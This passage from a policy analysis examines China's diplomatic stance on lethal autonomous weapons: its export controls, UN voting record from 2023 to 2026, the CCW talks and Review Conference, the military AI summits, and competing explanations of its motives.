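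China has its own export controls. According to the white paper, new regulations and a new control list for dual-use goods took effect in December 2024, under a law that also covers nuclear materials and military products. China justifies its system as a way to meet its non-proliferation obligations, in line with "common international practice and national development needs", and the supplier groups could justify their lists in much the same terms.

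The white paper does not discuss drones, where China's controls matter most for autonomous weapons. In July 2023 China's Ministry of Commerce announced that exporters would need licences for certain high-performance drones and for some engines, sensors and radio equipment, saying there was a growing risk that buyers would convert civilian drones to military use. A year later it also barred exporters from selling any civilian drone they knew was for military purposes. These rules are sensible, and they rest on the dual-use reasoning that China disputes when other countries apply it to chips. They also affect poorer countries. China is the largest maker of civilian drones, so a surveyor or farmer elsewhere may have no other affordable supplier.

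China's position is consistent if it treats controls based on a product and its use as legitimate and those that single out a country as undue. The white paper repeatedly calls for "nondiscriminatory" rules, and the Ministry of Commerce said that its drone controls were not aimed at any particular country. This test would be workable, and the American chip rules would fail it.

China has not kept to this principle itself. In December 2024, a day after Washington tightened its chip rules, the Ministry of Commerce banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in chips and other electronics. The ban restricted dual-use goods and named one country, although China could call it retaliation rather than policy. The ministry suspended it in November 2025.

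### Whether a weapons ban would reach civilian AI

A ban that covers only the use of autonomous weapons would not affect civilian research or trade, because only an attack with such a weapon would break it. China's argument about peaceful uses is therefore no reason to define the weapons narrowly in such a ban. For example, banning the use of the one-way drone with a target library would not affect the makers of its cameras and navigation software.

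A ban on development would be more likely to affect civilian work. A delivery drone company needs software to recognise objects, fly without a radio signal and perhaps coordinate several aircraft, and so does a weapons developer. Inspectors checking that nobody was building a prohibited weapon might have to examine civilian code. Companies would worry about their trade secrets, and governments might respond by controlling exports of components.

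The Chemical Weapons Convention gives some idea of the burden that controls place on civilian industry. Its inspectors visit ordinary factories because many industrial chemicals can also be used in weapons. According to China's State Council Information Office, China had received 701 inspections by the end of 2024, including 508 at civilian industrial sites, more than in any other country. China presents this as a record of good conduct, and the chemical industry continues to operate and trade. Inspecting software would be harder, which raises doubts about whether verification would work but does not show that a development ban would deprive anyone of civilian AI.

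China's experience with chemicals also suggests that barriers to access come from states' own restrictions rather than from the ban on weapons. In 2023, China joined fourteen other parties in proposing that states remove excessive restrictions on developing countries' use of chemicals for peaceful purposes. They made the proposal within the convention, and China did not ask to weaken the ban on chemical weapons.

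The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which seeks a ban, answered this argument in an April 2018 statement published by Human Rights Watch. Engineers and roboticists among its members suggested that states define the weapons by two functions, selecting a target and attacking it, "to avoid any disruption of the civilian uses of autonomy". A crop-spraying drone finds its own way around a field and an autonomous car recognises pedestrians, but neither selects anyone to attack. This definition addresses paragraph 9 of China's 2022 paper better than China's own definition does, because it separates weapons from civilian machines by what they do rather than by how advanced they are.

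It does not deal with enforcement. The campaign wanted to ban development and production as well as use, and a state enforcing such a ban might restrict sales of sensors or chips to countries it suspected of cheating. A treaty could limit that risk with a clause protecting civilian trade, as the chemical and biological weapons conventions do. China has not proposed such a clause for autonomous weapons, although one would directly address its concern.

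### What developing countries have asked for

China presents its argument as made on behalf of developing countries, and the votes for its resolution show that many of them share the complaint about access. Many of them also want binding rules on autonomous weapons. Acheson (2017) reported in *Do killer robots dream of eating sheep?* that most states at the group's first session thought a binding instrument was the best option.

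Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2018 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists a paper on general principles that Venezuela submitted for the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing countries. The movement called for a binding instrument with both prohibitions and regulations. The expert group's 2018 report includes that option and a proposal from Austria, Brazil and Chile to negotiate a treaty ensuring human control over a weapon's critical functions. Brazil and Chile have civilian technology industries to protect and evidently did not think such a treaty would harm those industries. Both proposals went further than the ban on use that China had offered that April.

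More recent votes suggest that governments see no conflict between the two aims. In October 2026, 163 states backed a separate resolution on autonomous weapons, according to the headline of Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Since the UN has 193 members, at least 75 of the 105 states that voted for China's resolution in 2024 must also have backed this one.

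## How China has voted since 2023 and how analysts explain its stance

China abstained when the UN General Assembly voted on autonomous weapons in 2023, 2024 and 2025. No state has a veto in the Assembly, and a government risks little by voting in favour because the resolutions are not binding. The totals below give votes in favour, votes against and abstentions.

| Year | First Committee | Full Assembly | China | United States | Russia |
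|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152 in favour | Abstained | In favour | Against |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | Abstained | In favour | Against |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | Abstained | Against | Against |
| 2026 | 163 in favour | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |

CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons* lists China among the eight countries that abstained in 2023, and the University of Padova Human Rights Centre lists it among the fifteen that abstained in 2024. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* records the 2025 vote. For October 2026, the headline figure from Stop Killer Robots counts only votes in favour. Thirty UN members did not vote for that text, and China's record makes another abstention likely, but the total cannot confirm it.

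One possible reason for the abstentions is the choice of forum. China calls the CCW "the most appropriate forum" for discussing autonomous weapons, but in 2024 the General Assembly created a second one. Human Rights Watch welcomed the new forum under UN auspices (*Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations*, 2024), and 96 states attended the consultations in May 2025. Russia voted against the 2024 draft and told the First Committee that the draft pursued "an unacceptable goal" (Russian Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*, 2024).

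The choice of forum explains the 2025 abstention less well. That year Austria and its co-sponsors dropped the mandate for further consultations, which disappointed campaigners, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). The sponsors asked the CCW's parties to finish the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations" and took note of the Secretary-General's call for a mix of prohibitions and regulations. China had divided the subject the same way in 2022, but it still abstained. It may have objected to the mention of negotiations, because it wants states to settle other matters before negotiating.

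Only Iran, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye abstained alongside China in all three years. The United States went from supporting the resolutions to opposing them, and Israel and North Korea went from abstaining to voting against. India voted against in 2023, abstained in 2024, and neither voted against nor abstained in 2025.

China has been more comfortable with a broader resolution on military AI. The Assembly adopted it in December 2025 by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. China neither opposed it nor abstained, so it either voted in favour or did not vote. The United States and Russia voted against. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that the American delegation feared "creating a global governance regime" with central control over the technology. The resolution set up informal exchanges in Geneva, and China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian,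 spoke at them in June 2026. According to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026), Shen called the military use of AI an irreversible trend.

### "When conditions are ripe"

In April 2018 China's delegation said it wanted to negotiate a ban, but its more recent statements attach a condition. In October 2024, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement of the Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Discussion on Conventional Weapons* (2024) said it was necessary to conclude a binding instrument "when conditions are ripe" and expressed hope for early consensus on "definition, characterization and scope". A year later, the ministry's *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons* (2025) made the order explicit, saying that China would support negotiations "when the conditions are mature" and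 that "prior to this" states should seek consensus on working characterisations and on the scope of regulation.

A characterisation describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon. China has not defined "scope", but the word presumably refers to which of those weapons the rules would cover, and perhaps to whether the rules would cover development and sale as well as use.

Governments normally settle what a treaty will cover during the negotiations, although it is reasonable to want to know this beforehand. The diplomats who wrote the blinding laser protocol were still arguing over its scope at the conference, so those talks could not have started under the condition China now sets.

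States have since partly met the condition. On 5 September 2026 the Dutch foreign minister announced that 128 countries had agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) records that by then more than 70 states considered the expert group's text a sufficient basis for negotiations. This makes it harder for China to argue that the subject of the talks is unclear. But the scope is still unsettled, and China has not said how to judge when conditions are ripe. Because the CCW works by consensus, China can in effect decide for itself when they are.

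### The expert group and the Review Conference in 2026

*美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), a Xinhua article, relays a Washington Post report that American and Russian diplomats had several safeguards deleted from the September agreement on the last day of talks. These included requirements that weapons work predictably and reliably, that states consider ethics when using them, and that a person review targets chosen by AI before a strike. The Post, which relied on documents and three people familiar with the talks, also reported that the two countries brought about ten lawyers each to a closed meeting and changed the text too fast for smaller delegations to follow.

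Some of the deleted language was close to China's own. The Chinese delegation had told the First Committee in October 2025 that military AI should be "safe, reliable and controllable", and China's 2022 paper made reliable use part of human control. Chinese diplomats therefore had good reason to defend the safeguards. Xinhua's article blames the United States and Russia but does not mention what China did during the negotiations.

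The Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, described it in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026). Russia blocked the opening session over the European Union's right to speak, and the delegates never adopted an agenda, so they worked informally all week. After talks through the last night, they agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" during 2027 and 2028. They did not use the word "negotiate", and they dropped "prohibitions and restrictions" at Russia's insistence. The instrument could be a binding protocol or a political declaration.

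Campaigners and reporters mostly blamed Russia and the United States. Activists criticised both countries in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (Arab News, 2026). *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Stop Killer Robots counted 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument and about a dozen against, naming the United States, Israel and Russia among the opponents. Lex International, a Geneva foundation that funds work on the issue, had named the same three countries and India in September, and neither list of names included China.

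The coverage focused on those countries and offers little evidence of what China argued for at the conference. However, in a working paper sent to the CCW's parties in November 2025, China had asked for the expert group to continue its discussions and make substantive progress soon, and for the parties to keep deciding by consensus. The conference extended the discussions, kept to consensus and made no commitment to negotiate. This result closely matched China's request, but Russia and the United States took the blame for it.

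### The military AI summits

China endorsed the document issued at the first intergovernmental summit on responsible military AI, but not those issued at the next two. In The Hague in February 2023, China and the United States both endorsed a general "call to action". In Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed a more detailed "blueprint for action", while China attended but did not endorse it. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 participating countries signed the declaration, according to Geopolitechs, and neither China nor the United States was among them.

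None of these texts is binding, so signing them would not have required China to stop any project. Instead of signing, China's delegation presented its own principles. The delegation's head, Li Chijiang, also said that China would "advance military intelligentization", meaning spread AI through its armed forces, while staying out of an arms race and keeping its policy transparent.

### What China is building

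Li was stating policy, and China has displayed some of the resulting equipment. Its military parade in Beijing in September 2025 included uncrewed combat aircraft, large uncrewed submarines and four-legged robots. That year Norinco, which once marketed a blinding laser, also unveiled a military vehicle, the P60. Norinco said the vehicle could carry out combat-support missions by itself using an AI model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In January 2026 state television broadcast a test in which one soldier supervised a swarm of more than 200 drones.

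These displays are good evidence that the Chinese military wants machines that need fewer people, but weaker evidence about autonomous attack. Observers cannot tell from a parade whether an aircraft chooses its own targets, and manufacturers have reasons to exaggerate. The drone test is the most informative because one person cannot steer 200 aircraft or examine 200 targets at once. The software must do most of the flying, and in an attack the soldier could at best approve targets in groups or cancel the attack entirely.

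China could have all of this equipment and still comply with the ban it proposes. A swarm that a soldier can recall does not meet all five of the ban's criteria, and neither does a supply vehicle.

### Room for China's own weapons

Lieber Institute contributor Gerald Mako sees that as the purpose of the criteria. Mako argues that requiring all five at once excludes many capabilities China is developing, and finds that China kept this threshold unchanged through the expert group's 2025 sessions. Mako thinks the position carries "little risk" for China and that the country faces no outside pressure to accept stricter rules.

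This explains the narrow definition better than any rival account. China's definition of the banned class would place almost no limits on its armed forces, and its condition that the time be ripe delays even those. The explanation also has some support inside China. According to Geopolitechs's summary of an article by Jin Liang, a Beijing Daily reporter, China's reasons for not signing in Spain included that it is catching up in military AI and needs room to develop and deploy it.

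However, Mako infers China's motive from the effect of its definition, and names no programme that a broader definition would have stopped. The explanation also does not account for why China offers a ban, when Russia and the United States protect their weapons more simply by rejecting new binding law. Weapons programmes also do not determine how a state votes. The Padova centre observes that many of the states that abstained in 2024 were investing heavily in military AI, but the United States was investing at least as heavily and voted in favour.

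### Ambiguity as a strategy

To explain China's call for a ban, Kania suggested in 2018 that China might be keeping its legal position ambiguous so that it could develop autonomous weapons while appearing to side with those who wanted to prohibit them. Kania connected this to "legal warfare", the Chinese military's doctrine of using law to constrain an opponent and deny it legitimacy. A public campaign against killer robots would put more pressure on the United States and other democracies, whose governments have to listen to voters, than on China.

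China's air force announced its drone swarm contest on the same day that China called for a ban. The timing proves little about intent, since the air force and the foreign ministry may not have coordinated. Kania's comparison with cyber security is stronger evidence. China denounced American "cyber hegemonism" at the UN while building its own offensive cyber forces, and in 2017 it reportedly rejected the final report of a UN expert group on cyber security.

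In 2025, however, China abstained on the autonomous weapons resolution. The United States had just turned against it, and a Chinese vote in favour would have isolated Washington further without creating any legal obligation for China. The abstention fits a wish to keep options open, which is the other half of Kania's account, but not a campaign to pressure or embarrass the United States.

Kania also gave a reason to take China's language on human control more seriously. The Chinese military answers to the Communist Party, prizes centralised command and hesitates to give its own officers much freedom, let alone machines. It would want a way to shut autonomous weapons off whatever China's diplomats promised, which makes China's commitment to human control more credible and also less of a concession.

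### Practice inside China

In their 2023 study, Qiao-Franco and Bode start from practices of human-machine interaction because they think that what people do with weapons shapes ideas of acceptable control, as formal rules do. They found mixed views of human control in China, which is a reason not to assume that the country has a single intention.

The delegates interviewed expected the technology to advance fast, so they may sincerely believe that the five criteria describe a real danger, even if the army finds them convenient. That would help explain why a country with large weapons programmes keeps offering a ban, and it would fit the changes in China's wording on human control. But interviews with diplomats are poor evidence of what generals want, and diplomats have an interest in defending their own text. Varied views inside the system also don't explain why China's votes have been so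 uniform.

### Reputation and unequal rules

Indian analysts at the Takshashila Institution read China's 2021 paper on military AI as an attempt to look like "a responsible international player". China's public statements since then fit this reading. In March 2026 a reporter asked the defence ministry about American demands that technology companies allow unrestricted military use of their AI. The ministry's spokesman, Jiang Bin, replied that humans must come first and that weapons must stay under human control, according to China Daily's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026).

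However, a government concerned mainly with its image would probably have signed in Spain and voted with the 164 states in December 2025, because both would have brought praise and no obligations. Concern for reputation explains why China does not vote against the resolutions, but not why it declines to vote for them.

Jin attributes the refusal in Spain mainly to unequal rules. On this view, "responsible use" is too vague, and the declaration did nothing to offset the lead of countries that developed the technology early. It could therefore lock in Western dominance and limit what developing countries may do for their own security. Jin also says that compliance with such rules is hard to verify, so each side fears that the other will cheat.

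The concern about early movers is serious, because rules that restrict new weapons after one side has tested and fielded its own would favour that side. The complaint about vagueness is not convincing, because China endorsed the equally general text in The Hague and included "responsible use" in its own four principles in October 2026. Concern for developing countries does not explain the abstentions, since most developing countries voted for the resolutions. Some Chinese commentators are also less interested in equal rule-making than Jin's account suggests. According to Yang (2026), in *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall*, the retired senior colonel Zhou Bo argued at Tsinghua University that China and the United States, as the dominant AI powers, should lead on the rules and not wait for Europe.

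### China beside the United States and Russia

China, Russia and the United States are all developing autonomous weapons, and none has accepted a treaty that would restrict its own. Russia voted against every resolution from 2023 to 2025 and used procedure to hold up the Review Conference. The United States voted for the resolutions under Joe Biden and against them under Donald Trump. China has been more consistent than the United States, though less so than Russia, and has been the least obstructive of the three in public. Unlike the other two, it accepts in principle that new binding law is needed.

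China is less open than the United States, since it has published no counterpart to the US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons. This gap may be shrinking. In June 2026 Trump ordered the directive revised within 90 days, and by late September the government had not published the new version. The 2023 edition contains several provisions similar to those American diplomats helped delete in Geneva.
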